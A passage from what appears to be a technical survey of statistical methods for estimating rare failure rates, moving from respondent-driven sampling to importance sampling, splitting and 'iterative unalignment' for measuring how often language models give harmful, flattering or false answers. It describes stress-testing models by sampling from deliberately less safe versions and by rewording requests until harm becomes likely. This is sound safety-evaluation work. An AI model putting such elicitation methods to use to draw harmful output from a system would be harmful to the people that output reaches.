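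The theorem describes what happens as samples grow without limit and people can take part repeatedly. Rohe therefore also simulated samples of up to 500 from populations of 10,000, with nobody taking part twice and each participant recruiting two others on average. As the samples grew, the design effect stayed roughly flat when $\lambda_2$ was 0.6 and rose quickly when it was 0.8. In samples of this size, the design effect also depends on how strongly the trait is linked to the division. For the trait with infection rates of 30% and 10%, the design effect for the 511 participants is about 10 rather than about 150.

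Giving out fewer coupons would help, but human recruitment may then die out. A program that walks among prompts avoids this because it can choose one successor at every step. This also keeps it below the threshold, although the bottleneck between groups remains.

### Confidence intervals that ignore the branching

The confidence intervals that failed so often in the 2010 simulations came from a bootstrap method Salganik proposed in 2006. The method sorts participants by whether their recruiter had the trait. It then builds artificial samples one person at a time, drawing each next person from those whose recruiter had the same trait status as the current person.

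Rohe points out that this produces a chain even when the original sample branched. The artificial samples never cross the threshold, so the intervals shrink at the usual rate while the real uncertainty shrinks more slowly. The simulated studies averaged 1.5 recruits per participant, which puts the threshold at $\lambda_2 \approx 0.82$.

The bootstrap also assumes that a recruit's trait depends only on the recruiter's trait, not on the recruiter's group. In the example with infection rates of 30% and 10%, the correlation in infection between recruiter and recruit is 0.056. A chain based on that correlation alone has a design effect of 1.1, but the actual branching sample has a design effect of about 10. The confidence intervals would therefore be about a third of the proper width, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about half the time. *Network Structure and Biased Variance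 Estimation in RDS* (2013) reports that this assumption failed in all 215 university and school networks it examined, and that the standard methods underestimated the variance as a result.

The *tree bootstrap* preserves the branching by resampling the seeds, then the recruits of each chosen seed, then their recruits, and so on. In *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling*, Green, McCormick and Raftery (2020) proved that the method is consistent, meaning that it gives the right answer in large enough samples, when every participant recruits the same number of people.

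Rohe compared several methods in simulated populations of 50,000, using 90% intervals. Intervals from Salganik's bootstrap contained the true value between 90% and 10% of the time, depending on how strong the bottleneck was. The tree bootstrap gave intervals that were too wide when the bottleneck was weak and too narrow when it was strong. Rohe's version also uses information about which groups recruit from which, and its intervals contained the true value at least 90% of the time at every bottleneck strength. To use it, however, the researcher has to know which characteristic marks the bottleneck.

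### Weighting by what each recruit adds

Wider intervals reflect the imprecision accurately but don't reduce it. Roch and Rohe (2017) showed in *Generalized least squares can overcome the critical threshold in respondent-driven sampling* that different weights can reduce it. Generalized least squares chooses weights that add up to one and minimize the variance, given the correlations between all pairs of participants.

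The two-group example shows why this works. If a recruiter's result is $y'$ and the recruit's is $y$, the recruiter's result predicts a part $\lambda y'$ of the recruit's. The remainder, $y - \lambda y'$, is new information, and these remainders are uncorrelated across recruitments even when the sample branches. Both $y$ and $y'$ average $\mu$, so the remainder averages $(1-\lambda)\mu$. Dividing by $1-\lambda$ and averaging over all the recruitments gives an unbiased estimate:

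$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum \frac{y-\lambda y'}{1-\lambda}.$$

Each remainder has variance $(1-\lambda^2)\sigma^2$, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\sigma^2.$$

This variance again falls in proportion to $1/n$, and for large samples it equals the variance from a single chain. Generalized least squares does slightly better by also using the seed's own result, and Roch and Rohe prove that it has the same limit. With 5% crossing, generalized least squares raises the effective size of the 511-person sample from about 3 to 28. It removes the extra variance caused by branching, but the extra variance caused by the bottleneck remains.

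For more complicated networks, Roch and Rohe proved that the variance falls as $1/n$ when everyone recruits exactly two people, and they expect the same for other patterns of recruitment. The proof assumes the researcher knows the correlations, but in practice she has to estimate them by sorting participants into groups, such as by race or school level, and counting how often members of one group recruit members of another.

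Roch and Rohe tested this version on the 29 Add Health networks with at least 1,000 students, drawing 200 samples of 500 students from each, with no student repeated within a sample. It greatly reduced the error for quantities that were hard to estimate, such as the share of Black students in networks where friendships divided along racial lines, and rarely increased the error for others. In some of their other simulations, it was more accurate with 500 participants than ordinary degree weighting was with 1,000. But when participants preferred some contacts to others, all the estimators, including the new ones, became highly biased.

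### Randomized and differential recruitment

Recruiters' preferences can also make a bottleneck worse. Suppose 20% of everyone's contacts are in the other group, but participants are half as likely to recruit any given contact from that group as one from their own. Then only 11% of recruitments cross between groups, and the design effect for a single chain doubles from 4 to 8. If each participant recruited two others, this preference would push the sample past the critical threshold.

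In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026) prevent participants' preferences from affecting who is recruited by having them list their contacts and picking from the list at random, as some early studies did. They intend the method for people who are hard to reach for practical reasons, such as workers during a pandemic, rather than for stigmatised groups.

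Visokay and colleagues simulated sampling from a population of 10,000 that was 70% female, starting with ten men under 22. In ordinary respondent-driven sampling, participants chose someone of their own gender 90% of the time, and the estimated share of women stayed well below 70% even as the sample grew to 3,000. When recruits were instead chosen at random from participants' lists of contacts, the estimate approached the true share much faster. Random selection still did better when 40% of those invited refused and participants listed only half of their contacts. However, the 90% preference favours random selection in this comparison. Random selection also does not remove the clustering in the network, because the lists reflect whom people know.

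A field test with garment workers in Bangladesh compared random selection with letting participants recruit the contacts they felt most comfortable referring. The researchers checked estimates of six characteristics against a 2017 survey. With Salganik's bootstrap, the 95% intervals contained the survey figure for one characteristic under random selection and none under participants' choice. The tree bootstrap's wider intervals contained it for five and four, respectively. Most of the improvement in coverage therefore came from the wider intervals rather than random selection. The results cover only men because the women's network was too disconnected for the method to work.

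When researchers cannot control which contacts participants recruit, they can try to model the choice. *Differential recruitment* means that participants favour some kinds of contact over others. In *Inference from Multivariate Differential Recruitment in Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, Reinoso, Acosta and colleagues (2026) compare the contacts that participants recruited with those they passed over to estimate how several characteristics jointly affect the choice. They then use the results to correct the weights.

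The tests used simulated networks of 1,000 people, about 16% of whom were infected. People tended to know others of a similar age, and infection was more common among older people. For each of nine combinations of clustering and preference, the tests drew 1,200 samples of 200 people. The table shows the typical error in percentage points for four of the combinations, using ordinary degree weighting and the better of the two new estimators.

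| Clustering by age | Recruiters' preferences | Degree weighting | New estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| High | None | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| None | High | 10.7 | 1.2 |
| High | High | 15.3 | 4.3 |

Clustering alone added little error to the degree-weighted estimates here, probably because age explains only about 3% of the variation in infection. Preferences added far more, and together with clustering they produced an error almost as large as the prevalence. The new estimator was much better, but when preferences and clustering were both strong, every method's confidence intervals still contained the true value less often than they should have.

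The method also needs information about contacts who never took part. In these simulations, that included whether they were infected. When Reinoso and colleagues applied the method to a survey of 375 Venezuelans in Santiago, they knew only how many contacts were in each age group and of each gender, so they had to simulate the individual contacts. Software can look up most characteristics of a prompt's neighbours, but finding out whether the system fails on them requires testing them.

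### Adapting the coupons during the study

Standard designs fix the number and value of the coupons in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Weltz, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for adjusting them as results arrive. The researcher first chooses an outcome to maximise within the budget, such as the number of participants who agree to an HIV test. A simplified model of recruitment predicts how many people each participant would bring in with different coupons, and what those recruits would be like. Whenever someone joins, a program uses the model to simulate the rest of the study and chooses an offer by *Thompson sampling*. It draws one version of the model at random, with versions that better fit the evidence so far more likely to be drawn, and chooses the offer as if that version were true. This allows it to try uncertain options as well as those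 that have already worked.

When the coupons are adapted, who enters the sample depends on earlier participants' results as well as on the network, and either dependence can make ordinary bootstrap intervals fail. Weltz and colleagues therefore construct confidence sets that are valid in finite samples even if the simplified model of recruitment is wrong. In their simulations, the adaptive design was significantly more efficient than fixed coupons or a single adjustment between two studies, and the confidence sets achieved their stated coverage without being excessively wide. The theory requires every permitted offer to keep at least a minimum probability of selection, however poor its results have been.

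## Adaptive sampling with recorded selection probabilities

Weltz and colleagues apply a general rule when they require a minimum probability for every coupon offer. A search can adapt to its results in any way and still give an unbiased estimate of prevalence if it meets two conditions. At each draw, the program must record the probability with which it picked that input, given everything that happened before, and every input on which the system fails must have a nonzero probability of being picked.

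A program that chooses its own tests at random can record each test's selection probability as it goes. In adaptive cluster sampling, by contrast, the tester must calculate inclusion probabilities from network sizes, and in respondent-driven sampling the researcher must infer them from reported contacts.

### Why the weights work

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the population, and let $\mu$ be the failure prevalence. Before draw $t$, the program uses all its results so far to choose a *proposal distribution* $q_t$, from which it draws the next input $x_t$. *Importance sampling* multiplies the outcome by an *importance weight*, the input's population probability divided by its proposal probability:

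$$z_t = \frac{p(x_t)}{q_t(x_t)}\,y(x_t).$$

This is the Hansen-Hurwitz idea with probabilities that may change after every draw. Once the past is known, $q_t$ is fixed, so

$$E[z_t \mid \text{past}] = \sum_x q_t(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q_t(x)}\,y(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,y(x) = \mu.$$

Each term has mean $\mu$ however the program arrived at $q_t$, because $q_t$ cancels in the expectation. The average of $n$ terms also has mean $\mu$ if the tester fixed $n$ in advance. The terms are dependent but uncorrelated, because $z_t$ has mean $\mu$ whatever the earlier terms were. The variance of their average is therefore the sum of their variances divided by $n^2$, as for independent draws.

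The cancellation fails for an input with $q_t(x)=0$, which drops out of the sum. *Defensive mixing* prevents this by drawing from the population with probability $\lambda$ and from the search distribution otherwise. The proposal probability of every input is then at least $\lambda\,p(x)$, so no weight exceeds $1/\lambda$.

The loop described earlier, which mixes fresh draws with tests near past failures, already has this form. Suppose a bank of 10,000 prompts contains 100 failures, and the search focuses on an area of 50 prompts, 25 of which fail. If 20% of draws come uniformly from the whole bank and the rest uniformly from that area, a prompt inside the area has a proposal probability of $0.2/10{,}000 + 0.8/50 = 0.01602$ and a weight of about 0.006. Every other prompt has a weight of 5. The raw failure rate is about 40%, but the weighted estimate averages exactly 1%, the true rate for the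 bank.

Its precision depends on how many of the failures lie in the area searched.

| Area searched | Share of fresh draws | Raw failure rate | Design effect of the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts with 25 of the 100 failures | 20% | 40% | 3.8 |
| | 50% | 26% | 1.5 |
| 200 prompts with 95 of the 100 failures | 20% | 38% | 0.27 |
| | 50% | 24% | 0.13 |

When the search has found only a quarter of the failures, its estimate is nearly four times as variable as one from random sampling, because the other three quarters are rarely drawn and heavily weighted when they are. The raw failure rates don't show this difference. Better precision requires a proposal that raises the selection probabilities of nearly all the failures by similar factors. The ideal proposal would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their population probabilities. Every weight would then equal $\mu$,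 and a single draw would give the exact answer, but building that proposal requires already knowing which inputs fail.

The recorded probability must also count every way the program could have picked the input at that step. A prompt in the searched area can come from a local draw or a fresh one, so its probability above is the sum of two parts. Recording only the part for the draw that produced the prompt would give it the wrong weight.

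### When the results decide when to stop

The proof assumes that the tester chose the number of draws beforehand. If the tester instead stops when the results look conclusive, the expected total of the $z_t$ still equals $\mu$ times the expected number of draws, as long as the run has a maximum length. But the estimate divides the total by the number of draws *in that run*, and the two are now related because a run with an early failure tends to be short. Random draws that stop at the first failure therefore overestimate the prevalence on average, even though, at a prevalence of 1%, the average run has 100 draws and one failure.

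Leaving out the last draw removes this bias when draws are random, but generally not when the search is adaptive. The fix requires the earlier draws to be interchangeable, and in an adaptive search the tenth draw comes from a different distribution than the first. The simplest safe option is to fix the number of draws in advance. A tester who does not know how many are needed can use one run to choose the number and a second run to compute the estimate. A tester who repeats the whole campaign many times can also divide the combined total by the combined number of draws, and the bias shrinks as the number of campaigns grows.

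### Following links through a prompt bank

Thompson (2006), in *Adaptive Web Sampling*, built a survey design on recorded probabilities. After an initial sample, the surveyor picks units one at a time. With probability $d$ the surveyor follows a random link from the *active set*, such as the failures found so far, to a unit not yet in the sample. Otherwise the surveyor jumps to a random unit among those not yet sampled. If $n_c$ units are already in the sample, $w_+$ links lead out of the active set and $w_i$ of them lead to unit $i$, then the probability that $i$ comes next is

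$$q_i = d\,\frac{w_i}{w_+} + (1-d)\,\frac{1}{N-n_c}.$$

If no links lead out, the surveyor picks at random.

This removes two of the difficulties with adaptive cluster sampling. The surveyor can fix the total sample size, and can leave a network partly explored without invalidating the estimate. The surveyor can also change $d$ during sampling, for instance by raising it after a promising find. *Adaptive network and spatial sampling* (Thompson, 2011) describes later versions that give links unequal weights, so the surveyor follows some more often than others.

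Because the surveyor never picks a unit twice, the weights need an adjustment. Each new pick yields an estimate of the total, made up of the sum of the values already in the sample plus the new value divided by its probability:

$$z_i = \sum_{j\ \text{already sampled}} y_j + \frac{y_i}{q_i}.$$

The second part is an unbiased estimate of everything outside the sample, so $z_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the whole. The average of the $z_i$ and the estimate from the initial sample is also unbiased for any $d$ below 1. If $d$ is 1, units without a link from the active set cannot be selected, and the average is no longer unbiased.

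Suppose a tester runs 200 random prompts from a bank of 10,000, finds two failures, and sets $d$ to one half. Ten links lead from the two failures to ten untested prompts. Each of these has a probability of $0.5/10 + 0.5/9{,}800 \approx 0.05$ of being picked next, so if one is picked and fails, $z$ is $2 + 20 = 22$. If an unlinked prompt is picked instead and fails, its probability was only $0.5/9{,}800$, so $z$ is $2 + 19{,}600 = 19{,}602$, nearly twice the number of prompts in the bank. Averaging over many picks moderates such values, but as Thompson notes, even the final estimate of a proportion can exceed one. Dividing by an estimate of $N$ built from the same probabilities keeps the proportion in range but adds a small bias.

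Thompson reduces the variance by the Rao-Blackwell method, averaging the estimate over every order in which the surveyor could have picked the same units. Twenty units have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders, so in practice a computer averages over a random sample of orders.

### Levelling the weights

Machine-learning researchers reached the same estimator from *active learning*, in which a program chooses examples for people to label. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, wanted an unbiased estimate of a model's average loss from examples chosen this way. Their "plain" estimator averages terms identical to Thompson's $z_i$, divided by $N$. They noticed that it gives more weight to early examples, even if the program picks every example at random, because the early values reappear in all the later sums.

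Their *levelled unbiased risk estimator* corrects this. If the program makes $M$ picks from $N$ inputs, and $q_m$ is the recorded probability of pick number $m$, then

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\,y_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

Every weight averages 1, whatever its position. If the program picks uniformly at random, every weight is exactly 1 and the estimate is the ordinary failure rate. The weights are also exactly 1 when the program tests the whole bank.

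In an example bank of three prompts, only prompt 3 fails, so the prevalence is one third. The program makes two picks. It first picks prompt 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, respectively. If that prompt passes, the program picks prompt 3 next with probability 0.8 and the other remaining prompt with probability 0.2.

| Prompt 3 comes | Probability | Raw failure rate | Ordinary importance weights | Plain estimator | Levelled estimator |
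|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 50% | 33.3% | 50% | 41.7% |
| Second | 0.4 | 50% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| Not at all | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **45%** | **25%** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** |

Ordinary importance weights are too low on average because the second pick can never be a prompt the program has already tested. The plain and levelled estimators are both unbiased, but levelling reduces the variance from 0.031 to 0.015.

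Many active-learning programs always pick the highest-scoring example, so every other example has a selection probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either turning the scores into probabilities or picking at random a fixed share of the time. If some inputs have zero probability at every step, the estimate is too low on average by the number of failures on those inputs divided by $N$.

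Kossen and colleagues applied the levelled estimator to evaluation in 2021 under the name *active testing*. A second model predicts where the system under test will do badly, and the tester checks those inputs more often. Correcting the bias from this uneven sampling is useful when measuring a system but can be unhelpful when training one. A neural network usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, which makes its training loss too low. Choosing hard examples pushes the loss up. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that these two errors partly cancel, so correcting only the sampling bias leaves the training loss too low.

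### Rare inputs and rare outputs

With a language model, failures can be rare for two different reasons. A chatbot that fails on 0.1% of answers might answer one prompt in a thousand badly every time, or every prompt badly one time in a thousand. If $r(x)$ is the chance that a single answer to input $x$ is a failure, the overall rate is

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x).$$

Some researchers estimate how often a randomly chosen input causes a failure. Others fix an input $x$ and estimate its failure probability $r(x)$. A small $r(x)$ for one prompt doesn't mean that other prompts rarely fail, and the average over prompts can be low even if a few nearly always fail.

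In an early study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random input strings would make a chosen word or word fragment the model's top prediction. The models had one to four layers and no randomness in their answers, and the target probabilities were between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random strings to find the true values, then gave each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary strings, and both did better than random sampling.

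By 2026 researchers were estimating rare failures on tasks that people give to models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks in one template in different ways gives about 100,000 questions, all equally likely in the population. Kim and colleagues tested three small models and counted a question as a failure if the majority of several answers was wrong.

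The failures were remarkably concentrated. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 81% of the failures on another template involved an area of 35. The search exploits this with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Start with every value of every blank equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of questions and keep the ones on which the model fails.
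3. Count how often each value occurs among the failures, using importance weights to correct for the current proposal.
4. Move the probabilities for each blank a tenth of the way towards these weighted frequencies, and repeat for ten rounds.

The estimate can also include samples drawn during the search, as long as each sample keeps the weight calculated from the proposal distribution in use when it was drawn.

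Defensive mixing matters here because the proposal multiplies the probabilities of separate blanks. A value that never occurs among the failures keeps $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of its original probability. A question with five such values keeps only 0.5%, so a failure on it would have a weight of 194. Defensive mixing limits the weight to 10 by drawing 10% of the final sample from the original distribution.

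For Gemini on one template, with a majority vote over 16 answers, uniform sampling needed 156 times as many runs as adaptive sampling to give a confidence interval of the same width. The ratio was 2.8 with 8 answers and only 1.06 with 4. Larger votes increase the gain because they remove more of the scattered mistakes and leave the ones tied to particular inputs. Across all the templates, most ratios exceeded 2, but there was no gain on a template where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues report the best of many combinations of search size and sample size, so a tester who has to choose both beforehand should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

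The estimates could distinguish between models that looked equally good. On one template, all three models were right more than 99.9% of the time, but their failure rates were 0.025%, 0.033% and 0.061%. These rates are for a majority of 16 answers, so a user who receives a single answer may well see more mistakes.

### Borrowing responses from a less safe model

For a fixed input, the tester samples responses. A language model writes a response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability, so the probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. If the tester has a second model that misbehaves more often, they can use it as the proposal, meaning they sample responses from it instead. They then weight each response by its probability under the model being tested divided by its probability under the second model.

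Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this on 313 harmful requests. To show why it was needed, they first compared Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response to each request with 10,000 random responses. The most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, while at least one of the random responses was harmful for 74%.

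They then altered each model to make harmful responses more likely. To keep the altered version close to the original, they mixed the two models' token probabilities or switched to the original after the first few tokens. They drew 1,000 responses per request from the altered version, and most of the weighted estimates agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary responses. On tests of flattery and made-up facts, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it improved accuracy most where misbehaviour was rarest.

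The comparison excludes requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary responses was harmful, and that sample was too small to check the estimates for those requests. At a probability of $10^{-4}$, 10,000 responses contain an average of one harmful response. Some estimates are as low as $10^{-12}$, where counting harmful responses directly is infeasible.

Angell and colleagues also found that $r(x)$ can change enormously with the wording. For one model and request, the estimated chance of a harmful response was about one in a million, but one of 25 innocent rewordings had a chance of 19%. They therefore estimated the risk for 30% of the reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, with good accuracy. But the split was random, so nearly every request had rewordings on both sides. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be a harder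 test.

### Splitting promising responses

*Splitting methods* copy responses that seem to be heading for a failure, without changing the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses at once, with equal weights that add up to one. At set points they pause and sort the unfinished responses into groups by how likely each seems to fail. They then resample within each group so that every group continues with about the same number of responses. Each group keeps its total weight, which its members share equally.

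Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to end in failure. The program makes 50 copies from these two and draws 50 from the other 98. Each copy now has a weight of $0.02/50 = 0.0004$, and each of the others has a weight of $0.98/50 = 0.0196$. The program then continues all 100 separately. If ten of the copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is $10 \times 0.0004 = 0.4\%$.

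The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, because the redraw picks responses in proportion to their weights, which keeps each group's expected contribution unchanged. But a poor grouping can make the estimate much less precise. In one test, a small model wrote children's stories that turned toxic about once in 80,000 attempts. Grouping at random required 5.6 times as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. Grouping by how toxic the story was so far required 2.6 times as many, because a story that will turn toxic usually looks harmless at the start. Grouping first by the model's internal activity and later by toxicity required about half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

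Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three harmful requests, with 1,024 responses per estimate and five repetitions. The average weighted ensemble estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But ordinary sampling would have been about as precise for the two requests that produced harm 2.6% and 3.8% of the time. With 1,024 responses, its standard errors would be 0.50 and 0.60 percentage points, while the weighted ensemble estimates had spreads of 0.52 and 0.76 points. The weighted ensemble was clearly more precise only for the third request, which produced harm 0.25% of the time. Its spread there was 0.07 points, compared with 0.16 for ordinary sampling.

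The main advantage of splitting may be that researchers can change the definition of failure after sampling. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same stories, the splitting estimates guided by internal activity stayed within about 2% of the true rate. Two methods with altered proposals gave estimates about 60% too low when their samples were reused, because those proposals had favoured only stories that met the original definition.

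### When a few weights dominate

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a weighted estimate into two parts. Let $r$ now be the share of responses from the proposal that fail, and let $\chi^2$ measure how unevenly the proposal favours some failures over others. It is zero when the proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. Then, with $N$ draws,

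$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right).$$

If half of the draws fail and $\chi^2$ is zero, 128 draws give a standard error of 9% of the true rate. If $\chi^2$ is 100, the standard error is 125%, although the tester sees just as many failures. The sampling design therefore has to keep $\chi^2$ small as well as make failures more common.

Long responses make this harder because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the proposal makes each of 50 tokens 10% less likely, the response gets a weight of $1/0.9^{50}$, or about 194. *Weight collapse* occurs when one or two such responses account for nearly the whole estimate.

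A common diagnostic is the *effective sample size* of the weights $w_i$,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of observations if the weights are all the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. For a failure rate, the tester should calculate it among the failures. Suppose 1,000 draws include 100 failures with a weight of 0.001 and one with a weight of 5. The estimate is 0.51%, and the effective sample size among the failures is 1.04. Without the one heavy failure, the estimate would have been 0.01%.

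Yang and colleagues' method, *iterative unalignment*, retrains a copy of the model in small steps to make the failure more likely. A penalty for moving away from the original model increases whenever the effective sample size falls below a target. Yang and colleagues tested the method on events whose probabilities they could check, mostly whether a given token appears in a response. A model outputs a probability for every possible next token, so each ordinary response gives information about a token even when that token does not appear. This let them measure probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$.

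For 60 events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ on the small model GPT-2, 128 responses from the retrained copy typically put 95% of the estimates within a factor of 15 of the truth. These estimates are rough, but ordinary sampling with the same number of responses would almost certainly have returned zero. At probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, ordinary sampling needed over 800 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy, even when retraining was counted.

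The gains were much smaller for events that can happen in more ways. When three given words had to appear in any order, the largest saving was a factor of 11. For the most common event of that kind (probability 0.7%), retraining made the method use about 150 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. A harmful response can also take many forms, so these events are probably the better guide to what a tester can expect.

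### Failures that the proposal never reaches

An estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is high, because effective sample size depends only on the weights in the sample. Suppose two kinds of failure each have a prevalence of 0.5%. The proposal samples the first kind often, with nearly equal weights, but gives the second a probability of one in a million per draw. In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 draws, the second kind never appears, so the effective sample size is high but the estimate is close to 0.5%, half the true rate. In the remaining runs, a failure of the second kind appears with a weight of 5,000 and raises the estimate to about 500%. The estimator is unbiased only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates when averaged over many runs.

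Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) observed this problem in practice in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They studied versions of Qwen3-8B trained to write secure code, and drew 1,024 responses from an altered version in which insecure code was common. They made two estimates from the same failures. The first uses importance weights. The second measures how quickly the probabilities of the sampled failures fall as the altered version moves back towards the target model, and extends that trend in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. This extrapolation is not unbiased, because the true trend may not be straight, but it came within a factor of three of a direct count for 37 of 41 targets.

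For some of the harder tasks, Reichherzer and colleagues also checked how many of the target model's actual failures had a matching program among the failures from the altered version. The table shows the estimate divided by the direct count for five of their twelve targets, so 1 means the two are equal.

| Share of actual failures with a match | Direct count of the failure rate | Importance weights | Extrapolation |
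|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.012% | 0.013 | 1.31 |
| 0% | 0.010% | 11 | 0.86 |
| 12% | 0.008% | 0.041 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.39% | 1.32 | 5.03 |
| 97% | 0.019% | 1.08 | 1.88 |

Importance weights did better when the altered version produced the right kinds of failure, but when it did not, they were wrong by as much as a factor of 77. The 95% interval for that estimate, 0.008 to 0.020 times the direct count, excluded the direct count because resampling the same responses cannot produce a kind of failure that none of them contains. In the second row, the whole estimate came from one rare failure that appeared by chance. The direct counts are also uncertain, since they rest on only 5 to 29 failures, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the largest errors.

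A tester cannot calculate the share in the left-hand column without already having the actual failures. One partial check is the average weight over *all* draws, including passes, which should be close to 1. This can reveal a proposal that undersamples a large part of the population, but in the example with two kinds of failure, the average would usually be about 0.995, too close to 1 to raise suspicion. A more sensitive check is to compare two estimates that rest on different assumptions, as Reichherzer and colleagues do. A large gap shows that at least one estimate is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

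Failures found in other ways, such as those reported by users, provide another check. The program can calculate the weight each one would have had if sampled. If a known failure would have had a weight of 5,000, the proposal gives too little probability to failures like it.

The fresh draws in a defensive mixture are the only part of the sample that does not depend on the search having covered the right areas. But they are no more informative than any random sample of their size. If 200 of 1,000 draws came straight from the population and none of them was a failure outside the area searched, the usual upper limit on the rate of such failures is 1.5%, and the other 800 draws do little to lower it.

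## Estimating what a search has not yet found

An upper limit on prevalence treats all undiscovered failures as one group. A tester who has found several kinds of failure may also want to know the *discovery probability*, the chance that the next test shows a behaviour not seen before. If the tests are random, the tester can estimate this probability from the number of behaviours seen exactly once.

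### Behaviours seen exactly once

Suppose a tester runs 10,000 random prompts, of which 120 fail, and sorts the failures into kinds. If 20 kinds have appeared exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of the discovery probability is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{20}{10{,}000} = 0.2\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of tests. Since the overall failure rate is 1.2%, about one in six future failures should be of a new kind. The method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work on the German Enigma cipher, a story that The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses to introduce it.

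To see why it works, imagine setting aside one of the 10,000 tests at random and treating the other 9,999 as the past. The test set aside shows something new only if its behaviour appears nowhere else, which is true of 20 tests in 10,000. More formally, let $p_i$ be the probability that a test shows behaviour $i$. This behaviour is still unseen after $n$ tests with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected discovery probability is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The chance of seeing it exactly once is $n p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, so

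$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

On average, the estimate equals the discovery probability one test earlier, so it is very slightly too high. The proof does not depend on how many behaviours exist or how common they are, but it requires every test to be an independent draw from the same distribution.

The tester also has to decide which answers count as the same behaviour. If every differently worded answer counts separately, nearly all behaviours appear only once and the estimate is close to 100%, while treating all failures as one behaviour leaves nothing to discover after the first.

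*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing by comparing testers with ecologists. Ecologists catch insects in a rainforest, sort them into species, and use the rare ones to estimate how many species they have missed. One such survey took 102 researchers 66 person-years and found 6,144 species in less than half a hectare. In software, each test corresponds to an insect, and its species could be the path it takes through the code or the kind of crash it causes.

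Böhme (2018) argues in *Assurance in Software Testing* that the ecological methods can extrapolate from tested inputs to untested ones even though a program's behaviour can change abruptly between them, because the methods use only the counts of each species. Some engineers had doubted that anyone could extrapolate this way for software, since testing a bridge at a few critical points works only because its behaviour changes smoothly between them. Böhme also argues that typical programs do not have branches that almost no input reaches, although it is easy to write a program that does.

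The counts also give a forecast. If $f_2$ behaviours have appeared exactly twice, ecologists estimate the number still unseen as $\hat f_0 = f_1^2/(2f_2)$, and the number that $m$ more tests will reveal as

$$\hat f_0\,(1-r^m), \qquad r = \frac{1}{1+f_1/(n\hat f_0)},$$

where $r$ is the share of the unseen behaviours that each further test leaves unseen, on average. If 10 kinds of failure have appeared twice in the example, the estimate is 20 unseen kinds. Another 10,000 tests should find about 13 of them and reduce the discovery probability from 0.2% to about 0.07%.

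If testing has found no errors, the chance that the next test finds one is at most the discovery probability, because any error would be a new behaviour. When the tests are independent, a limit calculated directly from the number of tests is often tighter. If none of 10,000 random tests fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%, whereas the Good-Turing bound would be 0.2% if 20 behaviours had been seen exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful to a tester who has already found some failures and wants to know about other kinds.

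### Adaptive bias

*Fuzzing* tests a program automatically by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. A *blackbox* fuzzer generates inputs without using earlier results. A *greybox* fuzzer records which code each input reaches, keeps an input as a *seed* if it reaches code that no earlier input reached, and makes new inputs by randomly changing its seeds.

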